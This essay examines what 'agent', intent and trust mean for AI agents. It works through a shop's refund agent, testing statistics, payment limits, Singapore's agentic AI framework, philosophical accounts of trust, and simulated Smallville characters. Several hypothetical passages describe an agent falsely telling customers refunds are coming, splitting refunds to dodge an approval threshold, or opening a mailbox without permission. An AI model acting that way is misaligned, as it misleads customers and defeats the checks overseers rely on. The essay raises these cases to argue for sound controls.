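# Trust and accountability for AI agents that choose their own steps: acting for a business and having intentions

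## What agent, intent and trust mean when software chooses its own steps

Businesses now use "AI agent" to mean software that is given a goal and works out its own steps towards it. Most current agents combine a large language model (a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text) with tools that let the model's output change other systems, such as a payment system or a customer database. The word "agent" has an older use in commerce, for someone who acts on behalf of another, and one in philosophy, for something that acts on intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether any software acts on intentions. When people ask whether they can trust an AI agent, or who is accountable for the damage it does, they often confuse these meanings, which can change their answer.

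### One complaint, handled twice

Suppose an online shop sells a customer two lamps at $40 each. She sends both back, receives $40, and writes to complain that the other $40 is missing.

The shop's first system passes her message through a fixed workflow with four branches that employees wrote in advance. An unwanted item returned within 30 days gets an automatic refund, a faulty item gets a replacement, and a parcel that never arrived prompts an inquiry with the carrier. Every other message goes to a member of staff. A language model may well read the message and pick the branch, but it can only choose among these four. Her complaint fits none of the first three, so it joins the queue for a person.

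The second system has no branches. It consists of a language model, the instruction "resolve the complaint", and tools for looking up orders and warehouse returns, tracking parcels, paying refunds and sending messages. It runs in a loop:

1. The model receives the goal, the customer's message and a description of each tool.
2. It generates a proposed step, which is to look up the order. In practice this is a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the order number.
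3. Ordinary software around the model carries out the look-up and adds the result to the text that the model receives next: two lamps, one refund paid.
4. The model proposes a check of the warehouse records. They show only one returned lamp.
5. A refusal would fit the records so far. The model's next output revises the plan instead, and calls the parcel tracker. The carrier collected two parcels from her address on the same day and delivered one of them to the wrong depot.
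6. The model calls the refund tool for $40, sends the customer a message and stops.

Nobody at the shop wrote that sequence, and a differently worded complaint might have led to a different one. The system could also have used the same tools to pay at step 3 without checking anything, or to refuse at step 4. Willison (2025), a programmer, reported a definition of agents from a workshop at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models: models using tools in a loop.

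Much current usage goes back to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. It divides "agentic" systems into workflows, where code written in advance directs the models and tools, and agents, where the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Both kinds of system may contain a language model, so the distinction depends on what determines the order of the steps. Refund requests appear in the post's examples of both. Sorting them into separate processes is an example of a workflow, while customer support that includes paying refunds is one of the two leading uses for agents. Schluntz and Zhang advised developers to choose the simplest design that works, because agents cost more and their errors can compound from step to step.

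Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) still defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use "rather than following a fixed script". It then lists four components of an agent: the model, the harness (the instructions and limits around it), the tools, and the environment in which everything runs. Strictly speaking, this list conflicts with the definition, because it makes the model only one part of the agent. The list is more useful for tracing a mistake, because the developer trained the model but the shop may have chosen the tools and written the instructions.

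Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what defines an AI agent, and it counts some software that runs on deterministic rules as agents. IMDA prefers two scales to a single yes or no. Action-space is the range of things a system can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. A system can be high on one scale and low on the other. A fixed workflow with permission to pay out $5,000 has a wide action-space and almost no autonomy, while a version of the second system that could only read records and draft replies would have a narrow action-space and a lot of autonomy. IMDA also notes that most systems in companies are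 hybrids, with rules for some steps and latitude for others. It is therefore simplest to use "workflow" for any sequence of steps that completes a task, and to call it fixed if people wrote it in advance and self-chosen if the system composes it while working.

The choice of definition has practical effects. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, complains that industry is largely writing the first draft of what counts as an agent, and argues that inconsistent definitions undermine how governments buy, test and oversee these systems.

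### Acting for someone and acting for reasons

When the shop calls its second system an agent, it is using the word in the business sense. An agent is a person or system to which someone has delegated a task and some discretion over how to do it, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. An estate agent, for example, sells a house for its owner. Economists study such arrangements in principal-agent theory. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026), a paper on the training of software engineers, lists the problems they create: the two sides have different information, the agent's actions can diverge from what the principal asked for, and the principal has to pay for monitoring. The shop has all of these problems. Its managers never read most complaints, and a system told to "resolve" them might do so by paying everyone who writes in.

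*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, separates two kinds of power over such a system. The principal controls the mandate, which authorises the system to act on the principal's behalf, and can revoke it. The owner keeps the system running and can switch it off. If an outside vendor runs the refund system, the shop can withdraw the system's authority to pay refunds, but the vendor may be the one who can shut it down. Whether or not a vendor runs the system, the shop is the deployer, the organisation or person that puts an AI system to work and gives it access to tools.

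Philosophers use "agent" in a different sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception ties agency to the capacity for intentional action, and intentional action to acting for reasons. The customer is an agent in this sense because she wants her $40, believes a complaint will get it, and writes for that reason.

Some accounts of agency have weaker requirements. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees, including representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, planning, and learning from feedback. On this account, even a robotic vacuum cleaner has some agency. Current AI agents have higher profiles, although people still set most of their end goals and the systems supply the sub-goals and plans. In the lamp case, the shop set the goal of resolving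 the complaint, and the system added the sub-goal of tracking the parcels. Whether agency also requires consciousness is disputed, as *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) notes, and some philosophers see an account's appeal to mental states as a shortcoming when it is applied to machines.

Agency in the stronger philosophical sense requires intentions of one's own, and it can occur without delegated work, and vice versa. The customer acts on her own intentions and works for nobody. The vacuum cleaner cleans the floor for its owner and chooses its own route, but few people would say it has its own reasons for the turns it takes. A human clerk in the complaints department is an agent in both senses. She may want to go home early, or feel bound by a promise she made to a customer. Managers formed their habits of supervision by dealing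 with people like her. Delegating the same complaints to software doesn't settle whether the software has comparable desires or commitments.

The blog post *The word agent is ambiguous* offers a quick way to sort the cases by asking "who do they work for?" and "are they agentic?". It explains the second question in terms of leeway to act without instruction from a principal. But that leeway still belongs to the business sense of "agent". The shop can increase it by changing some permissions, and nobody would think the change had given the system new intentions.

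### Intention, intentionality and legal intent

An intention is a commitment to do something or bring something about, and it guides further planning and action. A manager who intends to clear the backlog of complaints by Friday books extra staff and turns down a meeting on Thursday. If she merely wished the backlog gone, she might do neither. People also bring about things they do not intend. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone intentionally turns on a light and, without intending to, alerts a burglar. The refund system's output contains plans that somewhat resemble the manager's, and theories of intention differ on whether that is enough for the system to have intentions.

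Intentionality, in philosophy, is the property of being about something, which is different from having an intention. The belief that the second lamp is in the warehouse is about the lamp, and so is the fear that it is lost, but a person can have either without intending anything. The terms are easy to confuse, even for philosophers. The encyclopedia entry just quoted uses "intentionality" for the purposeful character of intentional action, and later uses "intentional" for mental states with representational content. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* lists intentionality as a property of human agency and matches it to the skill of specifying precisely what one wants built, so it also means purposefulness. Intentionality and intention require different evidence. A researcher who found a pattern inside the refund model that tracked unpaid refunds would have grounds for saying that the model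 represents them, but she would not yet have shown that it intends to pay any.

Engineers also use "intent" to mean what the user wants. Anthropic uses the word this way when it warns that agents may misread users' intent, and the warning implies nothing about the machine's own intent.

Legal intent is the state of mind that a legal rule requires before it attaches a consequence. A court may have direct proof of it, infer it from conduct, or impute it to one party because of what another did. If the customer kept the second lamp and knowingly lied about returning it, her complaint may be fraud, but if she honestly misremembers, it is a mistake. One offence may require purpose and another only knowledge, and many rules do not require intent at all. Hornsby (1998), in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*, points to recklessness, negligence and strict liability as legal conceptions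 under which people answer for effects they did not intentionally bring about. Roughly, a reckless person takes a risk she knows to be unreasonable, a negligent person fails to take reasonable care, and strict liability applies however careful someone was. A finding that a machine had no intentions would therefore not, on its own, settle whether anyone owes the customer money.

### Trust, accountability and assurance

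Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform as needed, as people do when they step into a lift. Trust, on many philosophical accounts, is reliance plus an expectation of goodwill or kept commitments. Passengers are disappointed if the lift sticks between floors, but if a friend gambles away money she promised to keep safe, people usually call it betrayal. When Anthropic advised in 2024 that developers need "some level of trust" in an agent's decision-making, it was talking about reliance in this sense. The customer may trust the shop, which made her a promise about returns. Whether anyone could trust the refund system in the fuller sense depends on whether such a system can hold a commitment, which again raises the question of intention. A clerk can rely too heavily on the system whether or not it has intentions. IMDA warns of this tendency, called automation bias, especially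 with systems that have performed well in the past.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences. If the refund system pays the customer's $40 to a stranger, the shop has to find out where the money went and make sure the customer gets it. IMDA places this duty on the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them. It concedes that they may find the duty hard to fulfil when a system's actions emerge from interactions instead of fixed logic and when several companies each supplied a part.

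Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. A manager who saw the same error last week and left the system running deserves some, while one who took every reasonable care may deserve none but still has to ring the customer. Liability is exposure to a legal remedy or penalty, such as an order to pay damages. A company can be liable even if no individual there deserves blame, and a person can clearly deserve blame when nobody is liable, as when a clerk is needlessly rude to the customer. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

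Assurance is evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. For the refund system, it might be a thousand test complaints in which every payment went to the right account, plus reasons to think the test complaints resemble real ones. The same evidence would provide little assurance if the shop's owner moved the model to a pharmacy. Good assurance gives people grounds to rely on a system, and they can examine those grounds without first settling what, if anything, the system intends.

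Anyone who uses the second system, or has to judge what it did, faces three questions. The first is whether to treat it as an agent or only as complicated software. The second is what purpose calling it an agent would serve, since the word may help an engineer set permissions but be no use to a court deciding who should pay. The third is whether the answer depends on the system having real intent. If it had refused the customer at step 4, she would have been $40 short whether it meant to keep her money or merely produced a refusal, and it is not obvious which of the people handling her complaint would need to know the difference.

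## A company refund agent: what can be checked without settling intent

Suppose the shop wants its refund agent to handle real complaints. The finance director wants to know how often it will pay the wrong person, how much that could cost, and who would notice. She can get decent answers to most of these questions without deciding whether software can have intentions, but the error rate is harder to establish than it was for the four-branch workflow because the agent chooses its own steps.

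### What testing covers

A tester can send a complaint down each of the workflow's four branches and check that it ends correctly. That takes four tests, or perhaps forty with awkward dates and amounts. The language model that picks the branch can still misclassify a message, and nobody can test every message a customer might write. But a misclassified message can only lead to one of four outcomes, all of which the shop has already seen.

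Now give the refund agent eight tools and let it make up to six calls per complaint. If any tool can follow any other, there are 8 possible sequences of one call, 64 of two calls, and so on:

8 + 8² + 8³ + 8⁴ + 8⁵ + 8⁶ = 299,592

At one minute a run, trying each sequence once would take about 208 days. The count also excludes the inputs to each call (the order number, the account, the sum), so there are far more possible runs. Most of the sequences are pointless, such as tracking the same parcel six times, and a decent model will almost never produce them, but nobody can list beforehand which ones it will produce.

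Testers therefore take a sample. Suppose they run the agent on 300 complaints and find no failures. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of 300 clean runs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 clean runs. An agent that passes the 300-run test could still make nearly 100 mistakes a month at a shop that handles 10,000 complaints a month.

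Even that bound holds only if the runs are independent and the test complaints resemble the ones that will arrive. Testing 300 rewordings of the lamp complaint is closer to running one test than 300. If customers discover that a certain story gets them $40 without a check, the mix of complaints could change within days. A new model, a new tool or a rewritten instruction also makes the old result out of date. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* describes trust based only on a record of good performance as naïve because it assumes that future events will be like past ones, and the 1% figure depends on the same assumption.

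### Controls that work whatever the system intends

The shop can avoid part of this problem by putting some guarantees outside the model. Suppose every payment has to pass through ordinary software that refuses four kinds of refund: any above $50 that staff haven't approved, any to a card other than the one used for the order, any that would take the total refunded above the price of the order, and any at all once the day's payments reach $2,000. A tester can check these rules almost as easily as the four branches. They hold for all 299,592 sequences, provided the agent has no other way to move money. The finance director then knows that the shop can't lose more than $2,000 a day in refunds, whatever led the model to propose them.

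Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, generalizes this idea, arguing that reliability is first of all a property of a system's architecture, meaning how engineers divide it into parts and what they let pass between them. His running example is an agent that looks after the power systems of a fleet of autonomous vehicles. When one overheats, a generative model drafts an explanation and proposes steps. Separate components compare the steps with policy, try them in a simulation, and permit only reversible commands within set limits. If any check fails, the system does nothing to the vehicle and alerts a person. The chapter illustrates this design without measuring its performance, so the shop can't use it to estimate how many failures such checks would catch.

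To decide where the checks should go, Nowaczyk uses the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, an older scheme for building software agents that draws on Michael Bratman's philosophy of planning. He matches each of its terms to a part of a modern agent. The refund examples here are additions:

| BDI term | Part of the software | In the refund agent | What the shop can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Memory and the recorded state of the world | "One lamp reached the warehouse" | Where the record came from and how old it is |
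| Desire | Goals and constraints | Resolve the complaint within the refund limits | Whether the goal is clear and measurable |
| Intention | Active plans and tool calls | Pay $40 to the original card | Whether the reasons for paying still hold |

An "intention" in this scheme is an entry in a queue. An engineer can read the entry and delete it without deciding whether the system has a mind. The mapping also shows that the shop's instruction, "Resolve the complaint", isn't measurable as it stands, because a customer may stop complaining after giving up.

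Nowaczyk places one check, an adoption filter, before the system adopts a plan. For a refund, the filter could confirm that the order exists and that the records support the claim. An execution monitor checks for changes while the plan is under way. If a colleague refunds the second lamp by hand while the agent is still tracking the parcel, the monitor cancels the agent's payment. A reconsideration policy sets how often the agent may revise its plan and what should trigger a revision. If the agent revises too often, it runs up costs and may never finish, and if it revises too rarely, it acts on old information. When the payment service is slow to respond, the agent may also call it again and pay the customer twice, for a total of $80. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that makes a repeated command count only once.

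The value of human approval depends on the attention of the person who gives it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a paper about students who used a general-purpose AI agent, cites earlier evidence that users easily misjudge agents whose plans look plausible but contain subtle errors. A clerk who has already approved 200 refunds that day will probably approve the next one without checking it closely. The shop would do better to require approval only for steps that are expensive or hard to undo, and to show the clerk the two parcel records as well as the agent's summary.

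The payment rules can't help a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses, because her $40 refund never reaches the payment software. The shop could require a person to confirm every refusal, or have staff review a random sample each week. It would also need to control what the agent can put in a message, since even a message about a refund within the cap can reveal another customer's address.

Finally, the shop needs a log that the agent can't alter, showing every call, what came back, which rule allowed the next step and who approved it. A named owner has to read the log, with the authority to stop the system and the responsibility to answer for the system when the log shows a problem. Without such an owner, an error may continue for weeks even though the log recorded it.

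### Singapore's framework

IMDA's voluntary framework addresses many of the same points. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as a guide for enterprises that combines technical and non-technical measures. *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (Baker McKenzie, 2026) lists the framework's four dimensions: assessing and bounding the risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls and processes, and enabling end-user responsibility.

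To bound the risks, the shop would choose the agent's tools and refund limits before launch. Meaningful accountability would require the named owner and approvals that someone actually considers. The payment rules, tests and monitors are technical controls. End-user responsibility covers the customers and the clerks who work alongside the agent. Mondaq's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should train users enough to maintain their foundational skills. Clerks who forget how to trace a parcel can't tell when the agent has traced one badly.

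The authorities updated the framework on 20 May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version adds case studies of organisations that have applied it, covering multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and automation bias. Such case studies are good evidence that a control is workable, but much weaker evidence that it reduces failures. Showing that would require a comparison with similar companies that did not use the control. A company could work through all four of the framework's dimensions without deciding whether its agent has intentions.

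### Whether this amounts to trust

The finance director might now say that she trusts the agent, which could mean several things. Much research on trust at work starts from a model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). In that model, as *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) summarises it, trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to someone because of what one expects them to do. Three qualities make the other party trustworthy: ability, which is skill at the task; benevolence, which is the extent to which people believe the party acts in their interest; and integrity, which is honesty and adherence to principles.

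The 300 test runs are evidence of ability, but integrity needs a different test. *Assistant or Actor?* points out that the quality of an AI agent's output and its respect for the limits of its authorisation may diverge. An agent could pay the right customer the right $40 after searching a staff mailbox it had no permission to open, and a test that examined only the payment would pass it. The shop can deal with this by grading the steps as well as the result. Benevolence is harder to test because it concerns what the trusted party wants. The shop's controls provide no evidence about that and don't depend on it.

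*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that good collaboration between people and AI depends on calibrating trust rather than maximising it. The shop can't measure trust just by watching its staff, because the clerk who has given 200 approvals relies on the agent completely but may not trust it at all.

Philosophers disagree about whether trust adds goodwill or commitment to reliance. Baier argues for goodwill in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they depended on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep poison off the shelves, and also trust him not to want her harmed.

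Baier adds that goodwill isn't enough. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it, because she took on more than the parents had entrusted to her. An agent that pays the customer's $40 and then sends the carrier a legal threat has likewise taken on more than it was entrusted with. Baier thinks normal people can pick up the cues that show where their task ends. The shop can't count on software to do this, so it writes the limits into the agent's permissions.

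For Katherine Hawley, trust depends on commitment, and the motive doesn't matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and lets you eat the leftovers. You may come to rely on the food, but if he brings none one day, you have no right to feel betrayed. You might have that right if the two of you had planned to eat together. When the refund agent's message includes a promise to refund the money by Friday, most people would say the shop made that commitment.

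*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses distinctions like these to argue that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. Ryan was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted AI technology itself to be trustworthy, along with the people and organisations behind it. He says that someone who trusts another party to do something is confident that it will happen, believes the other party is competent, and is vulnerable if it goes wrong. All three conditions can hold when the other party is an AI. "Rational" accounts of trust require nothing more, but Ryan argues that they describe only reliance. "Affective" accounts also require the trusted party to be moved by someone counting on it, and an AI system doesn't care. "Normative" accounts require a party that people can properly blame if it lets them down. Ryan thinks AI fails this condition too, and worries that calling it trustworthy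 would divert responsibility from the companies that build and use it.

He was writing about the narrow AI of 2020, and he describes any emotional response from it as predefined and programmed. That description fits the refund agent less well, since nobody programmed its steps in advance. But his main point holds, because a system can choose its own steps and still not care whether the customer gets her money.

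*Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion, 2024) gives the most direct reply. It defines trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argues that things with functions have obligations of a kind. A heart ought to pump blood, and a working satnav in a moving car ought to find the right route. If a refund agent's function is to pay customers what the shop owes them, it ought to do so, and people can expect this of it in the same sense that they expect a friend to keep a promise. Kelp and Simion suggest that this kind of expectation separates betrayal from disappointment. If so, an AI system could betray someone. They add that people say they trust their cars, and that patients who don't trust a diagnostic system may refuse to rely on it even when it is better than a doctor at finding certain cancers. The argument about patients is weaker than the others because it gives a reason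 to want people to accept good systems, which Ryan could grant while still telling the patients that the system is reliable.

Kelp and Simion discuss a further problem that J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raised. YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching, might perform that function perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories, and it seems odd to call such a system trustworthy. Kelp and Simion answer that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories. This seems right, but it doesn't reassure the customer much, because a refund agent whose function was to pay out as little as possible would be trustworthy at that. She would need to know the agent's function, which may not be the one the shop advertises. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that Simion and Kelp distinguish a design function, which comes from the designer's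 intentions, from an etiological function, which comes from a history of successful performance. If the shop keeps whichever version of the agent closes the most complaints, closing complaints could become its etiological function, whatever the designers intended.

Ryan would say the customer's trust belongs with the company. People who use eBay rely on the website, he says, but they trust eBay and its staff. Fei Song similarly proposes that people can trust a whole network of humans and machines if the humans are trustworthy and the machines reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group of people unjustly even when every part of it is reliable or well-meaning. Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups at all. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, concedes that Hawley's arguments put the burden of proof on those who think it does,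 but defends trust in groups with an account based on commitments. A shop with a published returns policy fits that account fairly well.

All the checking makes the shop's own relationship with the agent look even less like trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car, and suggests that this is no longer trust. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car doesn't rule out trust in the same way. The daily limit on refunds is like the insurance, while the log and the execution monitor are more like following the car. But the refund agent has no feelings to hurt, so the shop loses nothing by monitoring it.

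### Situations nobody tested

The shop can use its test results, payment rules, approvals and log without the idea of intent. Intent is therefore largely irrelevant for complaints like those in the tests and for losses that the rules cap, but the argument for ignoring it is less convincing in new situations.

Two versions of the agent could pass the same 300 test runs even if training had made one act according to what the shop owes the customer and the other according to whether the complaint closes. Their behaviour wouldn't differ in the tests, because the test customers stopped writing once they had their money. It would differ if the payment service broke down for an afternoon. The first version would leave complaints open and pass them to staff, while the second would tell customers that their money was on its way, since that closes a complaint just as well as paying does.

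To predict what will happen during the breakdown, the shop needs a hypothesis about what the agent is pursuing. This hypothesis only has to attribute functional intent to the agent, meaning the organised pursuit of a goal, which people identify from behaviour and its causes. The shop doesn't need to suppose that the agent is conscious or has a secret wish.

One of Ryan's own examples also shows that motives can matter to people who merely want to rely on someone, once conditions change. He borrows from the philosopher Potter a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Ryan's point is that the women can rely on this man without trusting him. But suppose the government repeals the law. The women could then foresee worse treatment only if they knew his motive, because his record is spotless.

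The shop should test what happens when the payment service fails, which would take little effort. But a tester can't try every situation, and this one is much easier to think of once somebody suspects that the agent might be aiming to get complaints closed. "Pursuing closure" may be only shorthand for a pattern that training has left in the outputs, but an engineer who prefers to talk about patterns will make the same prediction and run the same test. She still has to make some claim about what will stay the same in cases she hasn't seen, which goes beyond listing past results.

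Knowing what the agent pursues also helps the shop find gaps in its rules sooner. A $90 refund has to wait for a member of staff, but two $45 refunds for the same order would go through immediately. Random errors might occasionally split a refund this way, but an agent whose behaviour consistently favours closing cases quickly might do it every time. The shop could close this gap by applying the $50 threshold to the total for each order.

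But the agent may not have a stable goal. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that large language models are highly inconsistent. If the refund agent checks the warehouse on Tuesday but pays an identical claim without checking on Wednesday, a hypothesis about its goal won't predict much, and the shop has to rely on its statistics and limits.

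### The case for fixed steps and against full autonomy

The shop could also reduce the number of untested situations by keeping the old workflow. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 monthly complaints fit the first three branches. Letting an agent choose the steps for those would add cost and variation for no obvious gain. The other 100, including the one about the missing $40, go to a member of staff. At 15 minutes each, they take her 25 hours a month, which is the most time the agent could save, before subtracting the time spent checking its work. A small shop may reasonably decide to keep sending these complaints to staff. A larger one might keep the branches for routine complaints and let the agent investigate the rest with read-only tools, leaving a draft for staff to approve.

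With fixed steps, the customer with the lost lamp waits longer, and a workflow that miscounts the 30-day limit will do so for every customer. But the error is the same each time, so staff can find it and correct it once.

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, make a more general case for limiting autonomy. They describe five levels, and at the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, a "router" picks between paths that people wrote, as the shop's workflow does. At the third, the model picks a tool and what to enter into it. The fourth level is "multi-step agents" like the refund agent, in which the model also controls whether the program continues. At the top are fully autonomous agents, in which the model writes new code and runs it. For each of 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency,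 the paper considers how the benefits and risks change as autonomy increases. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people face more risk as they cede more control, and that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents.

They draw the line at code for security reasons. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code could create breaches that the developers didn't foresee. If the shop added a ninth tool that could run any program, the figure of 299,592 would no longer apply, because the agent could make tools that weren't on the list. The payment rules would hold only if no program it wrote could reach the money by another route.

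This case doesn't rely on machines having intentions. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI agents have the mental states that philosophers usually require for agency, and they see this as one less reason to value greater agency in machines. To show why human control matters, they recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example supports a human check where a mistake could be catastrophic, but it is less relevant to $40 refunds.

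The paper also considers opposing views. Supporters of full autonomy have argued that it would help researchers understand human intelligence and could offset human error. Supporters of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking) expect it to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even a general intelligence should remain under some human control. Their evidence, which comes from research papers, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, supports the judgement that risk rises with autonomy. It can't show how steeply the risk rises, or whether a careful multi-step agent makes more mistakes than a tired clerk. They also report "no clear benefit" from full autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that assistance and relevance can improve as autonomy increases.

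The case against full autonomy depends heavily on how the term is defined. The paper's introduction defines it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels mentions only creating and running new code. Suppose the shop's agent writes a short script to add up a customer's past orders and runs it in a sealed environment with no network connection. That agent would be fully autonomous according to the table but not according to the introduction. The case against it is weak, because the shop can still list everything the script can access. The case is much stronger against a system whose code can get past the limits people have set, because a simple bug there could do as much damage as a deliberate plan.

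## A simulated character that writes its own plans: does it have intentions?

To predict what the refund agent would do when the payment service broke down, the shop needed a hypothesis about the agent's goal. Such a hypothesis can be useful without being literally true. Some philosophers have asked whether it could be literally true, so that software would have intentions in the same sense as the customer does. One example they can use is a simulated town whose characters plan their own days.

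Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, use these characters to argue that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. These systems, which they call language agents, are large language models with added software that lets them observe, remember and plan. They first argue that language agents have beliefs and desires. This doesn't establish that the agents have intentions, because people want many things they never intend to get.

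### How the characters plan

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the town, Smallville, and its 25 characters. Each character began as a paragraph of text about a person's job, habits and acquaintances. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, also began with an intent to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m.

The language model was gpt-3.5-turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT, and it kept no memories of its own from one call to the next. Everything lasting about Isabella sits in her memory stream, a list of dated English sentences. Before each call, ordinary software chooses which sentences to show the model by scoring them in three ways:

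- Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory is new. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8.
- Relevance measures how close the sentence is in meaning to the current situation.

The software rescales the three scores, adds them up, and includes the highest-ranked sentences that fit. A memory loses only about 11% of its raw recency score after a day without retrieval, so yesterday's party invitation can easily outrank this morning's toothbrushing.

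Two or three times a day, the model also receives the latest 100 records and draws general conclusions from them, which are added to the stream as "reflections". Without reflections, a student named Klaus chose to spend an hour with the dorm neighbour he passed most often, but with them he chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

Plans keep a character from repeating the same activity. If the software only prompted the model for what Klaus should do now, he would eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1, since lunch is plausible at all three times. So the model drafts each day in five to eight parts, then divides the parts into hours and the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. For Eddy, a music student, an afternoon of composing came to include a snack at 4:00 and a walk at 4:05. The software also stores the plans in the memory stream.

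One of the examples in the paper is Isabella's breakfast. Combined with the description of the software, it shows how a plan meets an obstacle:

1. The model receives a summary of Isabella and of her previous day, and generates a plan for today that includes making breakfast.
2. While she is cooking, a user changes the status of her stove from "turned on" to "burning".
3. The software adds this to her memory stream as an observation, and asks the model whether she should continue with her plan or react.
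4. The model's output has her turn off the stove and make breakfast again.
5. The software has the model rewrite her plan from that moment on.

Park and colleagues say that sentences such as "Isabella turns off the stove" are shorthand. They compare their characters to animated Disney figures and deny that the behaviour implies "genuine agency". But they don't support this with a theory of agency, and four philosophers' accounts of intention lead to different conclusions about whether a character making breakfast has intentions.

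### Davidson: reasons that cause actions

Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person who acts for a reason has a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief that her action will serve it. The desire and belief must make sense of the action and also cause it. A clerk might want to annoy her manager and know that paying a refund would annoy him, yet pay it only because the customer is owed the money. Her wish to annoy him would make sense of the payment, but it didn't cause it.

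Isabella's actions make sense in light of her records. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat a sentence in the memory stream as the best candidate for a belief, and a sentence about what the character wants as the best candidate for a desire. They point out that these sentences have meanings, affect behaviour, and roughly follow the generalisations of everyday psychology, which are the conditions the philosopher Jerry Fodor set for beliefs and desires.

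It is harder to show that the recorded desire caused the action. The model learned from human writing, in which people who notice a burning stove usually turn it off. It might have Isabella turn off the stove whatever she wanted, and her desire for breakfast would then have no more effect on the action than the clerk's wish to annoy her manager. An experimenter could check by giving a copy of Isabella a recorded wish to see the kitchen burn down. If she still turned off the stove, the recorded desires probably did not control what she did.

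Park and colleagues interviewed characters with parts of their memory disabled, and 100 people ranked the answers by believability. On a scale similar to chess ratings, the full system scored 29.89, the version without reflections 26.88, and the version without reflections or plans 25.64. So stored plans affect what the characters say in interviews. But the ratings measure believability, so they don't show that a recorded desire causes what a character does in the town.

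Davidson later saw that even causation isn't enough. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement, but he doesn't let go intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the desire and belief have to cause it in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying exactly what that way is. He would therefore say that Isabella acts intentionally if her sentences really are beliefs and desires, and if they cause her actions in the way that people's reasons do.

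### Anscombe: an answer to "why?"

G. E. M. Anscombe argues in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. The question doesn't apply if the person can truthfully say they didn't know they were doing it. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney use the philosopher John Schwenkler's summary, which has three criteria. The person knows what they are doing, knows it without observing themselves, and can explain it without observing themselves. For example, a man sketching a robot doesn't need to watch his hand to know that he is drawing.

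Isabella can fluently explain why she did something, but her explanation often draws on the wrong source. The software stores a character's own behaviour as observations, in the same form as everything else she perceives, so "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" is in the same list as "The refrigerator is empty". When she explains her morning, the model works out her reasons from this list, much as a stranger would.

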